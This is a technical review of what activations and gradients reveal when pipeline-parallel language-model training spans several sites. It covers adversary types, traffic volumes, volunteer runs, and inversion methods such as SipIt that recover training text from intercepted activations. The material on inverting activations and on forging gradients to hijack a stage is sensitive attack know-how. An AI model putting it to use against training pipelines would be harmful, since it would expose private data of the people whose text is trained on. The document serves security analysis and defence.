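# What Activations and Backward Signals Reveal When Pipeline-Parallel Training Spans Several Sites

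## Training a model whose layers sit at different sites

A large language model is a stack of layers, each with numerical weights that transform the layer's input. Training adjusts those weights until the model predicts text well. The biggest models are too big for a single machine. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a 100-billion-weight model alone take up about 200 gigabytes, and *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed for training at four to ten times the size of the model. Developers therefore spread the work over many machines. Because one location can supply only so much power, some of those machines may have to be in different data centres. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) aims to make training across data centres efficient.

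If the sites divide the model by layers, the link between them carries intermediate results computed from the training text. These are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, but they depend on the specific words in each document. Someone with the right tools may be able to reconstruct the text from them. Researchers call this inversion. How much text can be recovered depends on what crosses the link, who reads it and what that reader already knows.

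### One training step across a boundary

A model can be split into two stages, each a run of consecutive layers kept at one site, with site A running stage 1 and site B running stage 2. The text arrives at site A as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers. The hidden width d is 768 in GPT-2, a small older model that much of the research still uses, and 16,384 in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each layer then transforms these vectors with an attention step, which lets every position draw on the positions before it, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position separately. B sequences of T tokens enter and leave each layer as a B × T × d array of numbers.

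An activation is the vector that a layer outputs for one token. At the cut, site A sends one activation per token, in order. For a 1,024-token passage in GPT-2, it sends 1,024 vectors of 768 numbers each. Each vector reflects its own token and everything earlier in the passage.

Site B runs the remaining layers. The last layer gives every position a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The loss, L, measures how poorly those probabilities predicted the actual next token. The backward pass then works from the loss towards the input, calculating how L would change if each number along the way changed. At the cut, site B sends site A the derivative of L with respect to every activation that site A supplied, again as one vector of d numbers per token. Site A continues the backward pass through its own layers, and each site updates its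 own weights.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, write the forward half for any number of stages as

X_i = f_i(X_{i−1}; θ_i)

where X_0 is the input, θ_i stands for the weights of stage i, and X_i for the activations that stage i sends on. The backward half needs one more symbol, the activation gradient:

G_i = ∂L/∂X_i

With two stages, the first stage sends the activations X_1 forward, and the second sends the backward signal G_1 back. The boundary is the point between the two stages, and the front layers are the layers before it.

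An activation gradient is easily confused with a weight gradient, ∂L/∂θ_i, which tells a stage how to change its own weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OptPipe*, separate the two with a stage reduced to a single weight matrix W and a nonlinear function σ. For one token the stage takes in x, computes z = Wx, and sends on y = σ(z). On the way back it receives ∂L/∂y and does three things:

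- it works back through σ to get ∂L/∂z = σ′(z) · ∂L/∂y;
- it computes the activation gradient ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ · ∂L/∂z and sends it to the previous stage;
- it computes the weight gradient ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂z) · xᵀ and keeps it for its own update.

Each token has its own activation gradient, while the weight gradient sums the products from every token in the batch before it is used. *LightSplit* (2026) therefore notes that the receiving side of a cut has per-example activations, whereas an attacker on other kinds of distributed training often has only aggregated updates.

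Splitting the model does not change what it learns. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares the gradients of a toy network split at a boundary with those of the same network left whole, and the difference is exactly zero. This matters for privacy because stage 2 makes its predictions from X_1 alone, so X_1 must contain whatever information about the text those predictions rely on. This does not prove that the exact words are recoverable, since the front layers could in principle discard some of the wording, though no step in ordinary training requires them to.

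Real systems cut each batch into microbatches, small groups of sequences that go through the pipeline one after another. Without them, site A would sit idle while site B worked. Microbatches change the size and timing of the messages but not their total volume, and the stages still update their weights only after the whole batch has gone through. The stages also exchange a handful of other numbers per step. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) notes that most implementations combine the overall size of the weight gradient and a check for numerical errors across stages before each update.

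### Three ways to divide the work

The arrangement just described is pipeline parallelism, which *PipeDream* (2018) defined early on as grouping consecutive layers into stages and giving each stage its own processor. Each stage exchanges point-to-point messages only with its neighbours, sending activations to the next stage and activation gradients back to the previous one.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across machines. Each machine computes part of the layer's result, and the machines must combine their parts before the computation can continue. Avesani and colleagues count two such exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. The machines exchange activations and their gradients, so the content of this traffic is as revealing as that of pipeline traffic, but it rarely leaves the building. Chen and colleagues consider tensor parallelism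 unsuitable for links between distant data centres because it exchanges so much data so often.

In data parallelism, every group of machines has a full copy of the model and processes different text. The groups combine their weight gradients before each update so that the copies stay identical. These gradients cross the network once per update, are roughly as large as the model, and are summed over all the text that a group has processed since the last update. Large runs mix these methods. In one layout that Chen and colleagues analyse, a pipeline connects the data centres, while data-parallel copies of each stage synchronise inside each centre.

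### Split learning as a stand-in

Most of the evidence on what a boundary reveals comes from a different field, split learning. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) proposed a way for hospitals and financial firms to train a network on someone else's supercomputer without handing over their records. The data owner runs the first few layers and sends the output and the correct label to a server, which runs the rest, computes the loss and returns the gradient at the cut. Gupta and Raskar showed from the chain rule that this gives the same result as ordinary training, and in their tests accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set was 92.43% with the split and 92.45% without. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) worked out versions for medical use, including one that is effectively a pipeline, in which a chain of clients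 each run some layers and pass the output along.

Split learning, a method for keeping data private, and pipeline parallelism, a method for fitting a model into memory, therefore send the same two signals over the network. Gupta and Raskar conceded that Bob could build a decoder if he knew Alice's weights, but argued that he could not find them. They reasoned that a fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent arrangements, and that trying them all for 4,096 outputs would take longer than the age of the universe. The argument fails because all N! arrangements compute the same function, so an attacker needs to find only one. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) later showed that a server knowing only the architecture of the client's layers could recover inputs and build a working imitation of the client's part of the model. The concession also matters more now than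 it seemed to in 2018, because fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new data, usually starts from weights that anyone can download. Bob therefore often has a close approximation of Alice's layers from the start.

Language models add a difficulty that hospital images did not have. The label for each position is the next token, so the labels are the input text shifted by one place. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server that receives the labels to compute the loss therefore receives the text. U-shaped split learning, which dates from the original proposals, avoids this by having the client keep the last layers as well as the first and compute the loss locally. The model then has two boundaries instead of one.

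The arithmetic at the cut is the same in all these arrangements. Who holds what is another matter.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who computes the loss | Who owns the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part split learning | The client | The server, using the client's labels | Different parties |
| U-shaped split learning | The client | The client | Different parties |
| Pipeline run by one developer | The developer, as inputs at the first stage and labels at the last | The last stage | One organisation |
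| Pipeline run by several parties | Whoever supplies the data, plus the parties running the first and last stages | The last stage | Several organisations or volunteers |

In the third row, the threat is an outsider on the link or an intruder at one of the sites, and the parties in the run don't need protection from one another. Split learning instead assumes that the server itself may be used to infer private data from what it receives.

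Results from split learning carry over to a pipeline when they depend only on the activations, the gradients and a copy of the front layers. They carry over less well when they assume that copy is easy to get, because a model trained from scratch has no public starting version and its weights change at every step. The small scale of the experiments also limits how well the results carry over. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) reports the most careful recent measurements, but it uses GPT-2 with 124 million weights and passages of 32 tokens, and it tests attacks after training has ended.

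### Three kinds of adversary

A passive observer copies the traffic at a boundary and changes nothing. In Politis and Pappas's set-up, the observer records every activation and, during training, every activation gradient, but has no access to the text, the labels or the layers beyond the boundary. The observer could be an eavesdropper on the link or an employee at the receiving site who can access only the incoming data. Encrypting the link prevents an eavesdropper from reading the messages unless it gains access to one of the endpoints.

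Observers vary widely in what they know beforehand. By default, *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) gives the observer the public version of the front layers and some public documents to practise on. As a harder test, it gives the observer the front layers as they stood after training. Someone watching a private run from scratch would normally have neither version, but might still know the architecture or guess part of the data, since training sets draw heavily on public web pages.

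The next adversary is a participant that runs some of the layers correctly but tries to learn more than it should. The security literature calls such a party honest but curious. Encrypting the link does not stop it, because it must receive its inputs in readable form. The party running a middle stage i sees X_{i−1} and G_i when they arrive, computes X_i and G_{i−1}, and holds its own weights θ_i throughout. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, study this case for a user who fine-tunes a model on private data with other people's machines. They assume that the attacker can infer the whole architecture from its own layers and can download the base model, but cannot see traffic between other stages and has no information about the private data. In an ordinary pipeline, the party running the first stage already has the tokens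 and the party running the last stage has the labels, so only the parties in between need to reconstruct the text.

The third adversary, which may be a malicious stage or a relay on the link, can also alter the activations and gradients sent between sites. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists injecting false gradients among the ways to tamper with training traffic. This adversary sees everything a passive one in the same place would see, and it can also push the front layers to encode their input in a form that is easier to read. In the best-known version, the feature-space hijacking attack, a server prepares a decoder in advance and sends back forged gradients that steer the client's layers towards outputs the decoder can translate. False gradients leave traces, so the attacker risks detection. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*,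 a review of attacks on split learning, judge active attacks to be more powerful than passive ones but easier to detect.

An attacker's prior knowledge probably matters as much as their position in the pipeline. *UnSplit* needs the architecture but no sample data. PCAT doesn't need the architecture, but it trains its own imitation of the client's layers on a small set of similar data. Every inversion attack that Liu and colleagues tabulate requires the architecture, the client's weights, or sample data, so none of these methods works for someone who has only the raw vectors.

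### What there is to lose

The training inputs, the labels, and the model's weights can all leak at a boundary. Erdoğan and colleagues obtained all three with two attacks. One recovered the inputs together with a working imitation of the client's layers, and the other inferred the labels. In a medical classifier, the inputs and labels are separate secrets, such as a scan and its diagnosis, but in a language model trained to predict the next token, they nearly coincide. The label at one position is the input at the next, so an attacker who recovers either sequence has all but one token of the other.

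The owner of a model may want to protect its weights even when the training data are public. Long and colleagues consider a run by many participants in which the code and data could both be public, but nobody should ever assemble the complete set of weights, because the participants intend to recover their costs by charging for use of the model. The attacker in their scenario is after only the weights, and collects them one stage at a time by leaving the run and rejoining under new identities. A company fine-tuning a public model on customer records needs to hide the records instead, because most of the content of its weights is already on the internet.

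## Which splits send activations between sites, and how much they send

An observer can exploit only what crosses the link, and that depends on how the developer divides the model. Besides pipeline, tensor and data parallelism, large runs often use expert and context parallelism, whose traffic also depends on individual tokens.

### What each split puts on the wire

Avesani and colleagues give the size in bytes of the activation array that crosses a pipeline boundary as

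S = B × T × d × s

where s is the number of bytes per value, usually two or four, and the other letters have the same meanings as before. Hoang, He and Goudarzi (2026), in *GeoTrain*, a planner for pipelines on scattered GPUs, use the same formula and count the returning gradients as equally large. They estimate the time for each message as the link's latency plus its size divided by the bandwidth. They do this separately for each direction, because long-distance routes can be faster one way than the other.

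Tensor parallelism sends partial sums. The last part of a feed-forward step, for example, multiplies an array Z by a weight matrix W. Two machines can share the work if each holds half of the columns of Z and the matching half of the rows of W:

Y = ZW = Z₁W₁ + Z₂W₂

Each machine computes one of the two products, a partial sum with the same B × T × d shape as an activation array, and the machines exchange and add these partial sums to get Y. Each layer requires four such exchanges per training step, so a model with L layers requires 4L, compared with two for a pipeline boundary.

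To add partial sums efficiently, each machine usually totals half of the array and sends the finished half to the other machine. Someone reading the traffic in both directions therefore gets the complete total, which is what the attention or feed-forward step adds to each token's activation. No published attack seems to target partial sums, and existing attacks would need adapting, but there is little reason to think partial sums are much safer than activations. In the basic scheme, a participating machine doesn't need such an attack because it already has the layer's full input.

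Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If the experts are on different machines, the token's activation travels to each chosen expert and the result travels back. This exchange happens in every such layer, and again with gradients in the backward pass. An observer sees the activation and can tell the router's choice from its destination.

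The router's choices reveal most of the text even without the activations. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) used gpt-oss-20b, which routes each token to 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. They ran it over 100 million tokens of web text, recorded only which experts handled each token, and trained a second model to recover the tokens from those records. On new passages of 32 tokens, the second model recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that used only one token's record at a time recovered 63.1%, so the records of neighbouring tokens help considerably.

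Counting the possible expert choices makes this result less surprising. The router can pick 4 experts out of 32 in 35,960 ways, so its choices carry about 15 bits of information per layer and at most 363 bits over 24 layers. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. The choices carry less than the maximum because the router favours some combinations and its choices in different layers are related. Nuriyev and Kulp's measurements lower the upper limit to 206 bits, which is still far more than identifying a token requires.

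The result carries over only partly to training across sites. The decoder used the routing choices from all 24 layers, while a link between two sites would show only the tokens that cross it. The decoder was also trained on a finished model, whereas the router keeps changing during a run from scratch. Expert traffic contains the activations, so the attack matters most when an observer can see where messages go but can't read them. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest that an attacker may only need to detect which GPU is active at each moment.

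Context parallelism gives each machine a different stretch of the same long text. To process a token, each layer's attention step needs a key and a value from every earlier position, which are vectors computed from that position's activation. The machines therefore exchange keys and values in every layer. In Llama 3 405B, these total 2,048 numbers per token per layer, an eighth of the size of an activation, but each of the 126 layers has its own set.

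Keys and values can still reveal tokens despite their smaller size. In the first layer of a model like Llama, the value vector depends only on the token, so anyone with that layer's weights could compute the vector for each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries and look up the match. In later layers, the vectors also depend on the surrounding text, so a lookup table no longer works and an attacker would need an inversion method.

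### Why long links favour pipelines and data parallelism

Chen and colleagues extend their objection to tensor parallelism over long links to expert and context parallelism, since all three communicate inside every layer. One problem is latency, which they put at 30 to 100 milliseconds between cloud regions. A tensor split of Llama 3 405B needs 252 sequential exchanges in the forward pass. At 30 milliseconds each, every microbatch would spend at least 7.6 seconds waiting, while they estimate that the computation itself takes about 1.7 seconds. In a pipeline across two sites, each microbatch would wait only once in the forward pass. Work on other microbatches could in principle fill the gaps, but they note that tensor parallelism leaves little room for such overlap.

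The volume of traffic is also a problem, because every layer adds to it. With expert parallelism, the volume is hard to plan for because it changes with how the router assigns tokens to experts.

These are engineering limits, and some researchers have tried to overcome them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes two projects that spread a model's experts over separate machines. It also mentions an experiment with context parallelism by Pluralis, a company that trains models on other people's computers over the internet.

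For most developers, that leaves pipeline and data parallelism. Chen and colleagues compared the two by simulating the training of Llama 3 405B in two data centres. With a link of 4 gigabytes per second, pipeline parallelism was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. The gap narrowed as bandwidth grew and was negligible beyond 1,024 gigabytes per second. Latencies between 4 and 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each stage spends about 109 milliseconds computing the forward pass for a microbatch. The simulation favours the pipeline by assuming that the data-parallel copies synchronise after every step and that none of this traffic overlaps with computation.

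Software can also decide which sites receive the activations. The scheduler in *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) routes each job through cloud regions according to bandwidth and electricity prices. Hoang and colleagues choose both the GPUs and the cut points based on speed and energy use. In one of their tests, leaving out three of seven GPUs cut the time per step by 75%. A developer who relies on such tools may end up sending activations to a site because its electricity is cheap.

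### A worked example

Suppose that two sites train a model with the shape of Llama 3 405B, with a hidden width of 16,384 and 406 billion weights. Each step uses 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, the same batch as in Chen and colleagues' simulation. One pipeline boundary then carries:

- 2,048 × 8,192 ≈ 16.8 million tokens per step;
- 16.8 million × 16,384 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ values each way;
- 0.55 terabytes each way, at two bytes per value.

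If the sites used data parallelism instead, each would send the other about 4.06 × 10¹¹ values per step, or 0.81 terabytes. A tensor split would need 504 exchanges, each as large as the pipeline's single transfer, totaling about 277 terabytes each way.

For each token, 32 kilobytes cross the pipeline boundary in each direction. The token is one of 128,256 vocabulary entries, so its ID fits in 17 bits, and the activation is about 15,000 times as large. The activation therefore has more than enough room to encode the token, though this does not prove that the token is recoverable. Over a run of 15 trillion tokens, about half an exabyte would cross the boundary each way, more than most observers could store. This volume offers little protection, however, because an observer could pick out the documents it wanted, and the activations for a 1,000-token document take up only 33 megabytes.

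The two kinds of traffic grow for different reasons:

- pipeline traffic per boundary = tokens × d
- data-parallel traffic between two sites = updates × number of weights

Doubling the batch doubles the pipeline traffic per step and leaves the data-parallel traffic unchanged. Splitting the same batch among several copies of the pipeline doesn't change the total pipeline traffic, because each token's activations still cross the boundary once and the matching gradients return once. Adding a boundary between sites creates another link with the same load and another place where an observer could read the text.

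A pipeline boundary and data parallelism send the same number of values when the number of tokens per update equals the number of weights divided by d. With fewer tokens, the pipeline boundary sends less. Chen and colleagues list this threshold as 1.77 million tokens for Mistral 7B, 24.8 million for Llama 3 405B and 95.6 million for DeepSeek-V3. The threshold for DeepSeek-V3 is so high because it is a mixture-of-experts model, and experts add weights without making the activations wider.

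Chen and colleagues also report a ratio of 23.6 to 1 in the pipeline's favour for Llama 3 405B, but that figure counts only one sequence for each of 128 copies of the pipeline. For the full batch in the example, the ratio is about 1.5 to 1. Volume therefore explains only part of the threefold speed-up in their simulation.

Data parallelism can send far less than a pipeline if the sites synchronise less often. Epoch AI describes DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before exchanging updates, with only a small loss in performance. Averaged over 500 steps, the data-parallel traffic in the example falls to about 8 × 10⁸ values per step, more than 300 times less than the pipeline sends. A pipeline cannot delay its traffic this way because the next stage cannot start until the activations arrive.

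Data parallelism requires a full copy of the model, which fits in a data centre but not on a home computer with a single graphics card. So most runs that send activations over long distances come from groups that pool small machines.

### Who trains this way now

Pluralis has run three such projects since 2025, and its page *What is Agora?* gives their dates and sizes. Two detailed accounts cover the first two runs. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes Node0-7.5B, and *Agora*, by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), describes Pluralis-8B. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes IOTA, the rival project behind the largest model. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline between data centres. All five projects send activations forward and activation gradients back.

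| Run | Date | Size and layout | Traffic between stages | Traffic between copies of a stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion tokens; over 1,700 consumer GPUs | Compressed 100-fold | Weight gradients, compressed 64-fold, plus some weights every 5 steps |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 500 billion tokens; 7 stages; 330 contributed machines | Compressed 100-fold | 5% of the stage's weights every 20 steps |
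| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion tokens | Compressed; sent directly between machines | Small parts of the weights |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 1.1 billion tokens; 16 stages, 3 copies of each | Compressed 64-fold | Weights, about every 10 steps |
| GeoPipe test | 2025 | 8 stages on 64 processors in 3 regions | Activations and gradients over 120 km links | None, as there was one copy |

Compression is essential for the volunteer runs. Snewin calculates that one 4,096-token sequence in Node0-7.5B would produce 67 megabytes of activations at each boundary. At 100 megabits per second, each transfer would take about 5 seconds and a full forward pass about 3 minutes. Pluralis-8B had a hidden width of 5,120 and used 8.4 million tokens per step, so without compression each boundary would have carried about 4.3 × 10¹⁰ values each way, five times the number of weights in the model.

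Pipelines send less data relative to their computation as models get larger. Avraham and colleagues point out that doubling the hidden width doubles the traffic at a boundary but quadruples the computation in each stage, so the link needs half as much bandwidth per unit of computing power.

In Pluralis-8B, the stages exchanged messages through coordinating machines, which Avraham and colleagues call trainers, rather than directly. A trainer collected the activations from one stage and delivered them to the next. To save memory, the workers kept nothing between the forward and backward passes, so the trainer stored the activations and sent them to the receiving stage again, with the gradient, during the backward pass. Each activation therefore crossed the network three times and each gradient twice, which gave an eavesdropper more chances to capture them. Inverting the activations would give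 a trainer only the text it had already loaded.

The outside contributors are a better example of the participating stage. Pluralis kept the first and last stages on its own machines and let outsiders help run only the five in the middle. The contributors received activations and gradients, and apparently also enough to identify the tokens. The run's compression method subtracts a fixed embedding of each token before sending, and Avraham and colleagues state that both sender and receiver have this embedding. Each middle stage typically had about 15 machines, including four from Pluralis, so a contributor handled roughly one in 15 of the sequences. But outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, so many different people had access to part of the traffic. The training text was not confidential, because it came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text.

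Pluralis-13B dropped the central relay. Its machines pass microbatches directly to one another, so activations from every boundary no longer come together at the trainers.

Orion-100B is much closer to the size of a leading model, but its operators stopped the test after about two days because of the cost. Cruz reports that its 48 graphics processors were spread over five data centres in the United States. The model was split into 16 stages, so each token crossed 15 boundaries between stages, some of which may have been within a single site. Compression reduced each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. The operators rented the machines from several providers. They have not yet opened a run of this size to untrusted participants, but say they intend to.

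The GeoPipe test looks more like what a large company might build. Dai and colleagues trained Llama-2 models of 13 and 72 billion parameters across three data-centre regions, keeping tensor parallelism inside each machine so that only pipeline traffic crossed the long links. Those links had a combined capacity of 3.2 terabits per second, enough to send the 0.55 terabytes in the worked example in about 1.4 seconds.

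Dai and colleagues also suggest that a company renting outside computing power can protect its data by keeping the input and output layers on its own premises. This keeps the tokens and labels away from the rented machines. But those machines still receive an activation for every token, so the data are safe only if nobody can turn the activations back into text.

It is harder to tell whether any large laboratory has run a pipeline between sites. Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that Microsoft, Google and others were building connected data centres that they could use for a single training run. It expected training over the public internet to remain limited to smaller companies. Published accounts of large models often mention pipelines, but Avraham and colleagues present two such models as examples of training in a single cluster. Llama 3 405B combined tensor, pipeline, context and data parallelism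 on 16,384 GPUs, and DeepSeek-V3 used pipeline and expert parallelism. Avesani and colleagues find that technical reports on leading models often leave out how the developers divided the model and where they placed the processors, so a report that doesn't mention a pipeline between sites is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

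## Recovering exact text from activations when the front layers are known

An attacker who has a copy of the front layers can recover text by running guesses through the copy and comparing the results with the activations they recorded at the boundary. A match proves the guess right if no other text could have produced the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this condition almost always holds, and built an algorithm that finds the right text without trying every possibility. They tested it on prompts given to finished models, but the forward pass works in much the same way during training.

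### Why different texts give different activations

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Some steps inside a transformer are not injective on their own. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's average from each of its values, so adding the same number to every value beforehand doesn't change the result. Such steps could make two texts collide, meaning that they produce the same activation. But a language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are only finitely many up to a given length, and two of them collide only if their activations agree exactly in hundreds or thousands of values.

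The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the design of language model described earlier. Write r(s; θ) for the final layer's activation at the last token of a text s, when the model has weights θ. Suppose a developer sets the weights at random and trains the model for any finite number of steps. Then, with probability one, every pair of different texts up to the model's maximum length satisfies

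s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

For a single pair of texts, the proof looks at the squared distance between the two activations:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The texts collide only for weights that make h zero. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The function h is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series describes it exactly. Embeddings, attention, normalisation and smooth nonlinear functions such as GELU all have this property, and combining them preserves it.
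2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. h is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that keep the two texts apart. If the last tokens differ, the weights can pass the last token's embedding straight through. If the texts differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ.
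4. The weights that cause a collision therefore have measure zero, and a random starting point has zero probability of landing on them. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so the same is true of all pairs together.

The probability that training moves the weights onto this set, and so causes a collision, is zero after any finite number of steps, whichever batches the developer chose. Each step of gradient descent moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is also real-analytic. It can stretch and bend the space of weights, but outside a set of measure zero it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

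The same result applies at a pipeline boundary. The later layers compute the final activations r from the activations that cross the boundary, so two texts with identical activations there would also have the same r, which the theorem rules out.

The proof depends on assumptions that real training only partly meets. It covers plain gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, and excludes functions with a sharp corner, such as ReLU. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the proof to each layer separately and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but notes that the extension does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates. Most large runs use both. The extension also seems not to cover the router in a mixture-of-experts model, because the router makes all-or-nothing choices.

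The proof also assumes that activations have unlimited precision, whereas computers round them. At two bytes per value, one GPT-2 activation holds 12,288 bits. Specifying 1,024 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 16,000 bits, so some passages of that length must have the same rounded activation at the last token. Almost all of these passages are probably gibberish. A pipeline also sends an activation for every token, so no single vector has to identify the whole passage. Still, the theorem doesn't establish what happens in practice, so tests on real text are better evidence.

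Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two activations as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to the end of each. This gave up to 343 billion pairs per model, and again none collided.

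Those models had finished training. To study activations during training, von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and measured the distance between the activations of the hardest-to-separate texts, relative to the average length of their activation vectors. This ratio stayed at around 0.2 throughout. One small model is weak evidence, but the result gives no sign that activations are harder to tell apart at some stages of training.

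### Finding the text one token at a time

Only one text fits the activations, but it is hard to find because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ 20-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, makes the search manageable by using causal attention. The activation at position t depends only on the first t tokens, so an attacker who knows the first t − 1 has one unknown token left.

SipIt starts at the first position. It runs candidate tokens through the front layers until one reproduces the recorded activation, adds that token to the recovered text, and moves to the next position. With T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| entries, it needs at most T · |V| tests, or about a million for a 20-token prompt in GPT-2.

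The paper's example has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the true prompt is "a b". The table adds made-up activations of two numbers each.

| Candidate | Activation at position 1 | Activation at position 2, after "a" |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.7) |
| b | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.1, 1.2) |
| c | (−0.5, 0.4) | (0.9, −0.3) |
| Recorded at the boundary | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.1, 1.2) |

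The first recorded activation matches "a". The attacker then computes the second column using "a" as the known beginning, and finds that the second recorded activation matches "b". This takes at most six tests, three per position, while trying whole prompts could take nine. The difference grows quickly with prompt length, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by |V| but adds only |V| tests.

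SipIt rarely tries the whole vocabulary. It puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and calculates which way to move it to bring the resulting activation closer to the recorded one. After each move, it tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the vector.

SipIt still works if the recorded activation is slightly wrong. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidates at a given position. If the error in the recorded activation is below Δ/2, the right candidate is still the closest, because every other candidate is more than Δ/2 away. At position 2 in the example, the closest two candidates, a and b, are 0.86 apart, so any error below 0.43 is small enough. If the attacker records (0.3, 1.1) instead of (0.1, 1.2), the recorded point is 0.22 from b and 0.64 from a, so the attacker still chooses b.

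Nikolaou and colleagues' main test used GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, ten of them random strings of tokens. SipIt recovered every token of every prompt, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor. Testing candidates in random order also recovered everything, but took over an hour per prompt. SipIt was just as accurate on text the model had never seen as on text from GPT-2's training data, which matters because a training run constantly processes new text.

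SipIt also recovered all 50 of the 10-token prompts tested on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits (FP4). It tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, and took an average of 112 seconds for Mistral and 549 seconds for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. This shows that the method works on bigger models with coarse weights. It is weaker evidence that the method works on noisy activations, because an attacker who runs the same rounded model gets the same rounded results.

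### Deeper layers and longer texts

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text is harder to recover when the boundary is deep inside the model, where activations have more to do with meaning and prediction than with particular words. Both of its methods search for all the tokens at once. The first, for shallow layers, adjusts a full set of made-up input embeddings until the front layers turn them into something close to the recorded activations, then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. In deeper layers, the gradients that guide this search grew too large, reaching about 10¹² at layer 8, so the second method builds each embedding from a fixed set of basis vectors, which keeps the search stable.

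The comparison of methods used Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. F1 measures the overlap between the recovered and true tokens on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Layer | Method | Prompts recovered in full | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct search | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Direct search | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Basis vectors | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Basis vectors | 31.7% | 69.1 |
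| 24 | Basis vectors | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Basis vectors | 4.0% | 56.0 |

This kind of search is harder at deeper layers, but the activations there still seem to contain the text. F1 was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, which would be odd if each layer discarded more of the words. Dong and colleagues found that the search stopped improving earlier at layer 16, and they suspect that the optimisation caused the lower score. SipIt's results are consistent with this, since its running time on prompts of 20 to 200 tokens rose only slightly between the first layer and the last.

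Dong and colleagues recovered long prompts almost completely from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, reaching an F1 of 97.9 on descriptions of mental-health problems and 96.7 on medical questions with the best settings for each. A medical prompt of 4,112 tokens scored 86.9. They didn't recover any of these long prompts in full, but a reader of the recovered text would still learn almost everything in the original. Some of the mistakes were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", and others were stray fragments of foreign words or code.

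Recovery also depends on the model. From the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same method recovered 64% of the long prompts without error in one set of coding problems and 50% in another. Dong and colleagues suspect that an extra term in Qwen's attention step explains the difference, but they haven't tested this. Using a larger model did not reduce recovery in their experiments. With the same settings, F1 on the mental-health texts was 88.3 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 78.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one, although attacking the larger model took seven times as long and ten times as much memory.

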